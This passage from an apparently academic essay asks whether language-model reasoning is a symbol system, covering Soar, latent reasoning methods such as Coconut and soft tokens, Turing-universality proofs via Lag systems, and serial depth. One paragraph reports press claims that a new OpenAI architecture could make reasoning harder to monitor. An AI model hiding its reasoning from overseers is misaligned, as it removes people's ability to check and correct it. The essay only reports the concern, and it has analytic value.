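In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting program between ACT-R and Soar, six times in each direction. About 70% of the first versions contained syntax errors, but all the translations worked after people pointed out the mistakes, usually in two or three rounds. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models.

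In Yuan and colleagues' hybrid, the symbol system is clearly Soar. The language model only writes the rules, and once they work, Soar can solve the problem without it. Most coding agents, by contrast, call the model at every decision.

### The objection that ordinary code does the symbolic work

A critic can object that the exact symbol manipulation in an agent happens in the scaffold, where ordinary code finds the old line in the settings file, replaces it and saves the result. Programs have done that for decades, so on this view the agent's success with files shows nothing about the language model.

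The usual reply is that Soar also depends on ordinary code. Its rule matcher, decision procedure and chunking mechanism are written in C and C++, and people who build Soar agents never edit that code. Laird says that Soar is not committed to a particular implementation and could in principle run on simulated neurons. A C program matches a Soar agent's rules, but nobody concludes from this that the rules are not symbols. By the same standard, the code in a scaffold does not disqualify the whole agent from being a symbol system.

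The reply is valid but limited, because the code has a different role in the two systems. Soar's matcher handles every rule in the same way, almost entirely regardless of what the symbols mean. According to the Soar manual, a program could call its blocks "cubes" or "chandeliers" and run just the same, as long as the names were consistent. Everything specific to the task is in the rules, which are themselves symbol structures that a person can inspect and that chunking can add to.

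The meanings of names don't affect a coding agent's scaffold either, but the scaffold interprets only commands and scripts. The network interprets everything in English, including most instructions about what to do next, and the meanings of names affect how it interprets them. An instruction that says "chandeliers" in place of "blocks" will probably still work with a strong model, but the word brings in associations that wouldn't affect a production system's matcher. Much of the task-specific knowledge is in the weights, not in any expression the agent could read or edit.

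The critic is therefore right about the model but wrong about the agent. If a weak model replaces a strong one in the same scaffold, the file operations remain just as exact, but the agent stops fixing bugs. So the code's exactness cannot explain the agent's competence, and it is not evidence that the network handles symbols in the same way.

The more serious problem with this view is that too much qualifies as a symbol system. The computer that runs the scaffold would qualify with no language model attached, just as Newell and Simon's payroll computer does. Newell and Simon's stronger claim, that intelligence comes from working on expressions, can be tested in an agent by editing one file at a time and checking whether its behavior changes. Changing a line in one of Voyager's saved programs changes what the agent does in the game while the model's weights stay fixed, so the program partly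 determines the agent's behavior. Editing a note may change nothing if the model would have acted correctly without it.

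## The view that written tokens can be replaced by continuous vectors

The fifth view is that models write out their steps only because the generation loop requires a token at the end of every pass. The network computes with vectors throughout. If the loop passed a vector to the next step instead of a word, the model could reason without words and use them only for the answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

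*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) argues that words are a poor medium for reasoning. The model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each word in a chain of thought, although most words only make the text read smoothly and a few require difficult planning. The paper also cites brain-imaging studies in which language regions of the brain stayed largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. The comparison with the brain is the weaker argument, because a language model learned to reason from text, while people also learn in other ways.

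### How much one token carries

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 15 bits per token and compares it with a vector of 2,560 numbers stored at 16 bits each. The vector takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many.

Both figures are upper bounds. A token conveys 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the choice conveys less than a tenth of a bit on average.

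The figure for the vector is probably much less accurate. It counts every pattern of bits as a different message, but the next pass will treat many slightly different vectors alike, and training may not teach the network to use the available space. Extra bits can also be useless, as in Rothschild's comparison of a video with a sentence.

Later passes can use the activations stored at earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. But each layer can use only what lower layers computed at those positions, so a result that first appears in the last layer can get back to the first layer only through the chosen token. Feeding back a vector instead removes this bottleneck.

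### Coconut

Hao and colleagues called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works as follows:

1. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The network runs as usual up to its last layer.
2. Instead of choosing a token and looking up its vector, Coconut takes the vector from the last layer, called the last hidden state, and uses it directly as the input at the next position.
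3. This repeats a fixed number of times, for example six. A second marker then switches the model back to ordinary writing, and it gives its answer.

The network needs no new parts, because the hidden state contains as many numbers as a token's input vector. But an ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues trained it in stages, replacing the written steps one at a time. With one vector per step, the multiplication of 47 by 36 would go through these stages:

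```
Stage 0   question   47×6=282   47×30=1410   282+1410=1692   1692
Stage 1   question   [vector]   47×30=1410   282+1410=1692   1692
Stage 2   question   [vector]   [vector]     282+1410=1692   1692
Stage 3   question   [vector]   [vector]     [vector]        1692
```

At every stage, training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text. The first vector therefore only has to make the later steps and the answer easier to predict. It doesn't have to encode "282", and could in principle hold something more useful than the step it replaced. Bai and colleagues also removed the written steps gradually when they trained a network to multiply, but without replacing them.

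The stages turned out to be essential. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and tested it on school mathematics problems. It solved 34% of them after the full curriculum but only 14% when they skipped the stages and trained it on vectors from the start, which was no better than answering immediately. The model could do without written steps when it answered, but it needed them in order to learn. (Some of Coconut's remaining weakness was avoidable. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that its reasoning pattern collapsed when the model was in use, and that a modification raised GPT-2's accuracy from 34% to 41%.)

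### Soft tokens and looped layers

Soft-token methods keep the vocabulary but put off the choice of a word. The model computes its usual probabilities, then feeds back the average of the tokens' input vectors, weighted by those probabilities:

*e* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *e*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* and *e*ᵢ is its vector. With the probabilities from the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", a soft-token model feeds back 0.44 times the vector for "all" plus 0.33 times the vector for "the", and so on for the other tokens.

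This average lies between the vectors of real words, so it resembles the network's usual inputs more than a raw hidden state does. One version, Soft Thinking, therefore works on existing models without further training.

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, change the network instead. In the design Jonas Geiping and colleagues used in 2025, the initial layers process the input, a middle block runs repeatedly, and the last few layers turn the result into scores for the next token. According to the survey by Zhu, Peng and colleagues, each run of the block receives the original input and the previous run's output, and the loop can end once the output barely changes between runs.

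Suppose the network has two layers before the repeated block, four in it and two after it. Running the block once takes the input through 8 layers, and running it ten times takes it through 44, with no additional weights. The model can therefore use more computation for a hard token than for an easy one. But the loop finishes before the model chooses a token, so a looped model can still write out every step of its reasoning.

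### Several search paths in one vector

The most ambitious claim for latent reasoning is that a model can pursue several lines of thought at once in a single vector. A person who writes "try B first" has set option C aside, whereas a vector could represent both options.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that this is possible for one kind of problem. The model receives a list of one-way links between points, and has to decide which of two destinations it can reach from a starting point. Here is a small case:

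```
A → B → D
A → C → E
G → F
```

The question is whether A leads to E or to F. A written chain might go from A to B and then to D, reach a dead end, and have to return for C. In the proof, the vector after *c* steps is instead

*t*_c = (1/√*n*) Σ *u*_v

where the sum runs over the *n* points within *c* steps of the start, and *u*_v is the vector for point *v*. The first thought combines A, B and C, each with a weight of 1/√3, or 0.58. The second combines A, B, C, D and E, each with a weight of 0.45. To answer, the model compares the second thought with the vectors for E and F. It finds 0.45 of E and none of F, so it chooses E.

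A two-layer network can search a graph using continuous vectors as its thoughts. The first layer attaches to each link a record of where it starts and ends. The second layer uses the current thought to find every link that starts at a point the thought already contains, and adds the points where those links end. A final operation removes other points with very small weights and makes the remaining weights equal. The number of steps depends on how far apart the points are, not the number of branches, and no known method for written chains is as fast.

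The proof assumes that the points' vectors are all at right angles to one another, so that none can be mistaken for a mixture of others. This requires about as many numbers in each vector as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A real model's vectors contain far fewer numbers, so they would have to overlap.

### Whether trained models search this way

Hao and colleagues presented evidence that Coconut can keep more than one possible next step open while it reasons in vectors. They interrupted its latent reasoning and made it continue in words. In one problem with invented categories, the most probable next step after one vector was "lempus", at 0.33. After two vectors it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lay on a different branch. The model could not have reached "rorpus" if it had already committed to "lempus".

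But a model can give such answers without using the vectors to find them. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained GPT-2 and three newer small models on the same kind of problem, then removed the vectors and asked for the answer immediately. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. When they decoded GPT-2's vectors, the final answer was already the leading candidate at the first step. The model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and then kept it through the later steps.

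Hao and colleagues' own results hint that the vectors added little on the logic problems. A version of their model that went through the same curriculum without vectors got 95.5% of the problems right, against 97.0% for Coconut. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained models that could each answer immediately, after reasoning in writing, or after reasoning with vectors, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic problems, vectors had almost no advantage over an immediate answer, so the gain had probably come from training on worked solutions.

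Small networks trained from scratch behave differently. Zhu and colleagues trained one with two layers, and its vectors matched reachable points much better than unreachable ones, as the proof predicts, even though the training data showed only the best path for each problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues confirmed that such networks depend on their vectors by removing them from a two-layer network, which cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Wider vectors helped much more than extra layers, which makes sense if the vectors have to represent many points distinctly.

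Researchers have found superposed search only in small networks built for the purpose, and soft tokens in large models show little sign of it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and at regular intervals replaced the soft token with the single most probable word. The activations with and without the replacement had an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) likewise concludes that models given soft tokens rely mostly on the top-ranked word.

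There were also few alternatives to preserve, because the model usually gave one word nearly all the probability. When the probability was more spread out, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", so mixing them did not combine different plans.

These tests look for alternatives in the form of words, so they could miss a model that represents two strategies at once in some other form. But ordinary training does seem to discourage mixtures. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal blends of random tokens to Pythia-1B, the trained model settled on a few candidates in its last layers, while a copy with random weights did not. The effect grew steadily during training.

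### Methods from 2026

Coconut's vectors can go unused because the training loss is computed only on the text that follows them. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives each vector its own training target, which is to represent a whole written step as a weighted mixture of the step's tokens.

The weights depend on position so that the mixture preserves the order of the tokens. Take the step "3+3=6" and give its five tokens weights in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. The mixture then contains 20 parts of "3", 8 of "+", 2 of "=" and 1 of "6". Only 16 + 4 makes 20, so "3" must have been the first and third tokens. With equal weights, "3+3=6" and "6=3+3" would give the same mixture. The target vectors therefore preserve both the tokens and their order, although a trained model only approximates these targets. Suleymanzade and colleagues call the vectors multiplexed tokens, after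 the technique of sending several signals down one wire. Multiplexed tokens outperformed earlier latent methods on mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning is also harder with vectors. It improves a model by comparing several attempts at the same question, but a model that feeds back vectors makes the same attempt every time because it never draws a token at random. *LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the token probabilities before forming each soft token. Training then moves the model toward the soft tokens from attempts that ended in a right answer. In the paper's tests, this worked slightly better than the same kind of training on written steps.

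Other methods switch between words and vectors, but they differ in when they use each. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) train the model to insert latent steps where its prediction of the next word is uncertain, which gives it more time to compute. In *THINKROUTER*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do the opposite. Their software writes an ordinary token when no word has a high probability, and uses a soft token only when one does. They suspect that averaging several weak and incompatible options produces noise, and their method was more accurate than using soft tokens throughout.

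That result fits poorly with the idea of parallel search. A mixture should be most useful when several options are open, but that is when Xu and colleagues avoid it. When one word dominates, the soft token is already close to that word.

### How widely models use latent reasoning

The published training experiments used models that are small by current standards. Hao and colleagues worked with GPT-2, Zhou and colleagues with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues with models of up to 8 billion. Methods that need no training have been tested on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

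Liu and colleagues found that Coconut's average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems fell from 50% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 42% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model uses separate sets of vectors for reading tokens and for scoring them, so its hidden states look less like normal input. Liu and colleagues got better results by feeding back a blend of the hidden state and a soft token.

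No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that a released model reasons in continuous vectors. The closest thing is a September 2026 press report, which Hashim (2026) describes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that calls the technique "recurrent depth". The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report is true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

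If the report is right, the effect on written reasoning depends on which design OpenAI chose. Looped layers would lengthen the hidden computation before each token, so more of the reasoning could happen there, but the model could still write a chain of thought. Feeding vectors from one step to the next, as Coconut does, would remove the intermediate steps from the text.

### What remains of the text

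In Coconut, the string of tokens is no longer the complete state, which removes the best argument for treating the text as the symbol system. Halfway through the reasoning, the string contains only the question and a marker, and everything the model has worked out so far is in the vectors.

Without random noise, the vectors depend only on the question and the weights, so someone who lost them could recompute them. But they would have to redo the reasoning from the beginning, because there would be no written steps to start from. With the noise that Zhou and colleagues add, even redoing all the reasoning would not recover the vectors unless someone had saved the random numbers. In a looped model, by contrast, if the loop starts afresh for each token, the string is still the complete state, as it is in a model without loops.

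Latent reasoning can therefore remove the level of text that one could describe without mentioning the network. An ordinary chain of thought already has gaps, where the model computes something without writing it down, but each gap lasts only one forward pass. In latent reasoning, the gap can last as many passes as the designers allow. The question and the answer are still text, but nothing at the level of text explains how the model got from one to the other.

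### Whether a vector that decodes into a word is a symbol

The vectors may still be symbols. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written reasoning as discrete and symbolic, and latent reasoning as continuous and flexible. But Newell and Simon defined designation by what a pattern does in a system, so continuity alone does not stop a vector from being a symbol.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for ordinary reasoning steps in the vectors. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. When the researchers compared Coconut's vectors with the vocabulary, the best matches included 30, then 40, then 70, which are her minutes on crosswords, on sudokus, and in total. Across four models, they recovered a complete correct solution from the vectors in 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems the models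 got right, if they allowed numbers from the question to fill gaps. They found solutions taken from other problems in only 2% to 8% of cases.

They also changed numbers in the question. If Carmen solves six crosswords instead of three, the vector that decoded to 30 should decode to 60. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could confirm every step of a solution in 67% of correctly answered problems when they required all three such changes to succeed, and in 93% when they required only one.

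This shows that the vector depends on the number of crosswords. Designation also requires that the later steps depend on the vector, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational. A direct test would replace the vector for 30 with the vector for 60, leave the question unchanged, and check whether the answer changes from 70 to 100. If it did, the vector would designate a quantity for the process that computes the total, just as "282" can in a written multiplication.

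Such a vector would still be a limited kind of symbol. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators such as "+" or "×" in the vectors. The vectors seem to hold results, while the weights determine what to do with them, so there is little sign that the network interprets anything in the vectors as an instruction. Multiplexed tokens are closer to full expressions, because their targets include the operators and the order of the whole step. But Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to Smolensky's vectors could also be raised against these mixtures. Edits like those of McCoy and colleagues would be needed to show whether the parts of a mixture have separate effects.

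The vectors may also decode so well only because researchers trained these models on written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during its initial training might produce vectors that match no words. Those vectors could still designate, but researchers would have to run experiments to find out what each one stands for, as they already do with activations inside a single forward pass.

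## Whether universal computation makes the text a symbol system

Newell and Simon called a physical symbol system an instance of a universal machine, and researchers have since proved that several language models are universal too. Even if universality is enough to make something a symbol system, whether these proofs show that a model's written reasoning is one depends on how they work.

They all use the Turing machine as their standard. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines which symbol to write, whether to move the head left or right, and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. Showing that a system can imitate one universal Turing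 machine is enough to prove that the system is universal, or Turing complete.

### From idealized networks to real models

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that imitates it. At each step, the transformer produces a vector containing the machine's state and the symbol under the head, and later steps can read all the earlier vectors. The transformer does not store the tape, so it recovers a cell's contents by finding the last step when the head was there and copying the symbol the machine wrote.

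Keeping track of positions on an ever longer tape requires numbers of unlimited precision. Pérez and colleagues showed that their transformer is no longer Turing complete if its numbers have a fixed number of digits. They also chose the weights by hand, so the proof does not apply to any model a company has trained. Each step passes a vector to the next, so the process is closer to latent reasoning than to a written chain of thought.

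Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. A deterministic model that can read only a limited stretch of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Schuurmans therefore added an unlimited external memory and a simple parser that copied values between the memory and the model's text.

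The system imitated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. For example, if the machine was in state A and the current cell contained 1, the model had to work out from a short conditional instruction that the machine should write 1, move right and stay in A. The parser then updated the memory. The model got all 29 such cases right, but the setup was fragile. Schuurmans could get the model to follow "if-then" instructions reliably, but not "if-then-else" instructions.

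One objection to this result is that the parser did some of the computing. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) raises this objection and removes both the parser and the separate memory, leaving a language model, a string of tokens and a loop. It analyzes this setup using the Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

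### A Lag system by hand

A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols of the string, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Here is a system whose rules look at two symbols at a time:

```
aa → b     ab → b     ba → a     bb → a
```

Suppose the string is aab. It begins with aa, so the system adds b to the end and deletes the first a, which leaves abb. The run continues like this:

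```
string    first two    added
aab       aa           b
abb       ab           b
bbb       bb           a
bba       bb           a
baa       ba           a
aaa       aa           b
aab       (back to the start)
```

This system only replaces each a with b and each b with a, so it returns to the original string after six steps. A Lag system with a longer list of rules can compute anything a computer can.

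Greedy decoding with a sliding window has the same form. If a model can take in *N* tokens, its next token depends only on those *N* tokens, so one could write a rule for every possible window, with the window on the left and the model's choice on the right. The loop adds the chosen token to the end of the string and moves the window forward by one token. The token that leaves the window can't affect anything later, so the loop could delete it without changing the output.

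Every deterministic language model is therefore equivalent to some Lag system, but this is not a useful description of the model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of just two tokens, the Lag system would have more than 16 billion rules. It was harder to show that a real model can run a universal Lag system.

The proof also needs an unusual loop. Normally, a model reads the most recent tokens and writes the next one directly after them. In the proof, when the string is longer than the window, the model reads from the front of the string and adds its output to the end. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this might seem "peculiar", since the model learned to predict the token right after the window.

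### A queue in place of a tape

A string that loses symbols at the front and gains them at the back is a queue. It can serve as a Turing machine's tape, even though the machine's head can move in either direction and a queue is read only at the front. If the rules copy each symbol unchanged to the back, the string rotates like a ring and every symbol eventually returns to the front.

The position of the head can then be a mark on one of the symbols. Suppose the tape holds w, x, y and z, and the head is at y, which has a star. To move the head left, the rules copy each symbol to the back without a star, unless the symbol after it has one, in which case the copy gets a star too:

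```
w   x   y*  z      copy w
x   y*  z   w      copy x and add a star, because y has one
y*  z   w   x*     copy y without its star
z   w   x*  y      copy z
w   x*  y   z
```

After one trip around the ring, the head is at x. Moving right is much harder, because a rule can respond to a symbol and the one after it but not to the one before it. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by sending signals around the ring at different speeds until one stops at the right place. For a string of 100 symbols, simulating one step of the Turing machine takes 200 rule applications if the head moves left and 980,400 if it moves right.

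The tape must also be able to grow. When the head reaches the end of the used part, a special rule adds two symbols instead of one. Without such rules the string would keep its original length, and Schuurmans and colleagues proved that such a system is not universal. Their loop therefore lets the model write more than one symbol before the window moves. The model marks the end of its output with a stop signal, which the loop discards.

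### Why a finite check is enough

Schuurmans and colleagues used this method to turn the 15-state Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each symbol combines the contents of a cell, the machine's state if the head is on that cell, and any signal for moving the head. They represented each symbol by a pair of tokens and put all the rules into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every request. Given this prompt and two symbols at a time, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly under greedy decoding.

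The 2,027 correct answers are enough to prove the whole computation correct because they cover every case that can arise in it. However long the string becomes, each request contains the same system prompt and two symbols, and the list has a rule for every pair that can come up while the machine is running. Greedy decoding gives the same reply to the same request. So if the string is correct before a step, it is correct after it, and by induction the whole computation is correct. The same number of correct answers would not prove that a model can add any two numbers, because it might get the next pair wrong.

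The guarantee covers only the exact model and method of calculation that the researchers tested. Chodavarapu and Xu's experiments with the key-value cache showed that even greedy decoding can produce different tokens when rounding errors differ. Researchers also can't repeat a check once a company retires the model, as happened with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, January 2026) therefore used a Llama 4 model with public weights. Its Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search revised the system prompt based on the rules the model got wrong, until the model got every rule right.

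### Untrained networks

The paper's more surprising result is that networks with random weights can be universal too. An untrained network can't follow a prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues instead gave it a codebook that assigns a vector to each of the 249 symbols. For the codebook to work, when the network receives the vectors for two symbols, its output must be closest to the vector for the symbol that the rule requires.

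Two additional networks learned the codebook, while the random network stayed unchanged. The researchers tried 30 random initializations with three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network, and one that updates some of its own weights as it reads. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run found a codebook that made the network apply all 1,857 rules correctly. Some runs needed only about 1,000 training steps.

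Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds programmability, which they define as how easy the system is to direct, but does not give a language model its computing power. A trained model accepts instructions in English, while a random network needs a codebook that only an optimization procedure could find. They also argue that when a model fails at logic or planning, a suitable prompt exists in principle but nobody has found it, so the failure doesn't show a limit on what the model can compute.

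The conclusion about computing power follows from their results, but "programmability" understates what training does. An office computer could also prove theorems with the right program, and if it failed without one, we would not blame the user's instructions. When someone asks a trained model for 47 × 36, the method for multiplying comes from the weights, not from the question, so training has added something like a program as well as a convenient way to call it. Schuurmans (2025) notes in *Language Models and Computation* that further training to make a model more programmable "faces severe computational limits".

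Universality doesn't require a neural network. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram model, a table that gives the next symbol for each combination of the previous three, can imitate any Turing machine when run in their extended loop. If a lookup table and a random network can both be universal, we cannot use universality to tell whether a system thinks.

Newell and Simon could accept this, as they did for the payroll computer. They thought a symbol system needs further organization, and much of what a language model learns in training is that organization.

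### How much of the work the codebook does

The result on random networks would be less surprising if the codebook contained most of the answers. Pérez and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in 2019 and limited how much computation could go into turning symbols into vectors, to prevent "cheating". But their rule was meant to exclude elaborate calculations, and a fixed table of 249 vectors would probably satisfy it.

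The codebook has 249 × 64 = 15,936 numbers, so it could hold roughly 16,000 bits if each number stored about one bit. A list of 1,857 rules, each with one of 249 possible outputs, takes about 15,000 bits even if the rules follow no pattern, so the whole list would fit.

It probably stores less than that. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output vectors of transformers whose other weights were random. When memorizing a table of random associations, these networks stored about 0.4 bits per trained number, while fully trained ones stored 2.9. At the lower rate, the codebook would hold about 6,500 bits, less than half of what an arbitrary list would need. This is only a rough guide because the networks differ. The list is also far from arbitrary, since most of its rules keep the contents of the cell and change only the signals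 attached to it.

The random network is also needed, because the codebook gives each symbol its vector separately and only the network can make the output depend on both symbols. Other experiments by Zhong and Andreas suggest that random networks can contribute a lot. In one, random transformers typically reached 100% accuracy at deciding whether strings of up to 60 parentheses were balanced, even though the task's vocabulary of four tokens left very little room to store answers.

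In other constructions, the vectors do contain the program. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) proves that, with probability 1, a random transformer can imitate every transformer in a certain class. It also gives an explicit construction in which the input vectors store the parameters of the transformer being imitated.

The universal system in the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues is therefore the random network together with its codebook and the loop. In the other proofs, the rules also come from outside the network, because the system prompts for Gemini and Llama 4 list every rule.

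### Memory, errors and meaning

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of universality concern a family of models, with longer context windows or more precise numbers for longer inputs, rather than a single model. For example, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the precision can stay constant, but the window has to be as long as the memory the computation uses.

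For a model with a fixed window, Cui and colleagues show that computing power depends on the software that decides what the model reads next:

- If the software replaces old text with a summary, as coding agents often do, the system has a fixed amount of memory no matter how long it runs.
- If it slides the window forward and adds one token at a time, the memory is proportional to the length of the input.
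- If it can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model does.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict Schuurmans and colleagues. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, they prove that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. In a long enough text, the numbers that encode positions begin to repeat, and the attention given to a single token can round to zero.

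Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one earlier token in a text of *n* tokens changes the output scores by at most

*C* (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*

where *L* is the number of layers and *C* depends on the network. This limit approaches zero as the text grows. In arithmetic, however, changing one digit can change the answer. No fixed transformer can therefore do arithmetic of every length while always preferring the right token by some minimum margin. Whether one could do it without such a margin is still partly open.

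They then prove that an agent is universal if it calls transformers repeatedly and keeps its text in a separate memory. This removes the apparent conflict, because the single transformer in their negative result has to read the whole growing text, while Gemini read a fixed prompt and two symbols at a time. The loop stored the rest of the string and chose the next two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues call their model "unaided", which is fair in that it has no parser, but the loop still manages an unlimited memory. Their universal system is therefore a very small version of the whole agent program, and supports the fourth view more directly than the view that the text alone is the symbol system.

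The proofs also assume that every step is carried out correctly. Suppose instead that a model makes one random error per million rule applications. With a string of 100 symbols, a single rightward move takes 980,400 applications, so the model would complete it without an error only about 38% of the time.

An external memory can make ordinary calculations more reliable. Qiao and colleagues gave three models arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The models either solved the whole expression in one response or worked as agents, choosing one operation at a time and writing each result back into the stored expression. With 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. On short expressions they were sometimes less accurate, because each additional call could introduce a mistake.

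Finally, the proofs don't depend on the ordinary meanings of the tokens. Any distinct pairs of tokens could stand for the Lag symbols, provided the model still applied the rules correctly. In this respect the model resembles Soar's rule matcher. But when a model follows its own instruction to "add the two lines", it relies on what it has learned about those words. It can also read all its earlier working, not just two symbols.

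### Newell's link between symbols and universality

In 1980 Newell claimed that a symbol system, as he defined it, is universal, and that a universal machine can imitate any symbol system. The recent proofs are consistent with both claims.

The proofs give an example of a symbol system in generated text. When Llama 4 runs the universal Lag system, a pair of tokens can designate the contents of a cell, because later steps depend on it. The simulated tape can also hold a program that the machine carries out. These expressions designate things and the system interprets them, as Newell and Simon required.

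But universality only describes what a machine can do. A computer is still universal while it plays a video, but its universality doesn't explain how the video player works. Similarly, a model that can run a symbol system in its text may produce its usual reasoning by some other method. Newell's link holds as a claim about capacity, but it does not establish the stronger claim that he and Simon made about architecture.

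Nor does a lack of strict universality count for much against the text, since every physical computer lacks it too.

### What evidence would bear on ordinary reasoning

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that proofs about chains of thought typically use the intermediate tokens to record a machine's state and tape. A trained model need not use its tokens this way. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a transformer that people could program entirely through prompts, but cautions that this does not mean a model learns to work like that. (What a chain of limited length can compute is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

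Better evidence would come from models writing under the normal loop, with their earlier steps in view. For example, a researcher could ask a model to run the small Lag system above, writing out each string, and insert the line "From now on, bb → b" once it has written bbb. The model will keep writing bbb at every later step if it interprets the rules in its text, but will write bba next if it is continuing the earlier pattern.

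The same test would be more informative with everyday instructions, such as a new method for dividing a bill, and with procedures unlikely to be in the training data. If models followed changes to these instructions and procedures over long chains, that would be good evidence that their text can work as a stored program. Researchers would also need to measure whether the error rate per step rises as the text grows. If it does, the text may work as a symbol system over short stretches but not long ones.

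On tasks with a small vocabulary, researchers could compare a trained model with a control network that has random weights and a learned codebook. If the control does equally well, the trained model's success on that task is not evidence that training taught it to reason with symbols.

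## What a written chain can compute that one forward pass cannot

A model's written steps might just report a result it has already computed. The clearest evidence that the text can contribute to the computation would be a problem that a model can solve by writing but not in a single forward pass. The proofs of universal computation don't provide such a problem, because they put no limit on how much the model writes and don't show what it could have computed without writing.

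### Serial depth

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a team can finish in three rounds by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last two. The number of rounds is the calculation's serial depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another.

A forward pass has almost the same serial depth whatever the length of the text, because the number of layers is fixed. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper limit for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. For a text of *T* tokens, the limit is

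4370 + 8 log₂ *T*

operations in a row, so doubling the text adds only eight. At the model's maximum length the limit is 4,490, and for the largest model in the family it is 11,662. Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so a pass contains far fewer steps of anything one would call reasoning.

Writing gets around the limit because each chosen token goes back in at the first layer. A chain of 100 tokens can therefore link 100 passes in sequence.

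### Circuits of fixed depth

To find out which problems need more depth than a pass has, theorists compare networks with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three restrictions:

- The depth is the same for inputs of every length.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, with any number of inputs. (A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.)

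These circuits can sort lists and multiply whole numbers of any length, so in principle a model could compute 47 × 36 without written steps.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. A small circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each operation in a layer. The hardest operation is attention, which averages numbers from across the text. MAJORITY gates make the averaging possible because they can count. Stacking the circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit whose depth still doesn't depend on the input. The argument assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which gives roughly enough bits to number the positions.

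### Tracking five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to give the final order. A model can write the current order after each swap:

```
start            A B C D E
swap 1 and 2     B A C D E
swap 2 and 5     B E C D A
swap 1 and 3     C E B D A
swap 4 and 5     C E B A D
```

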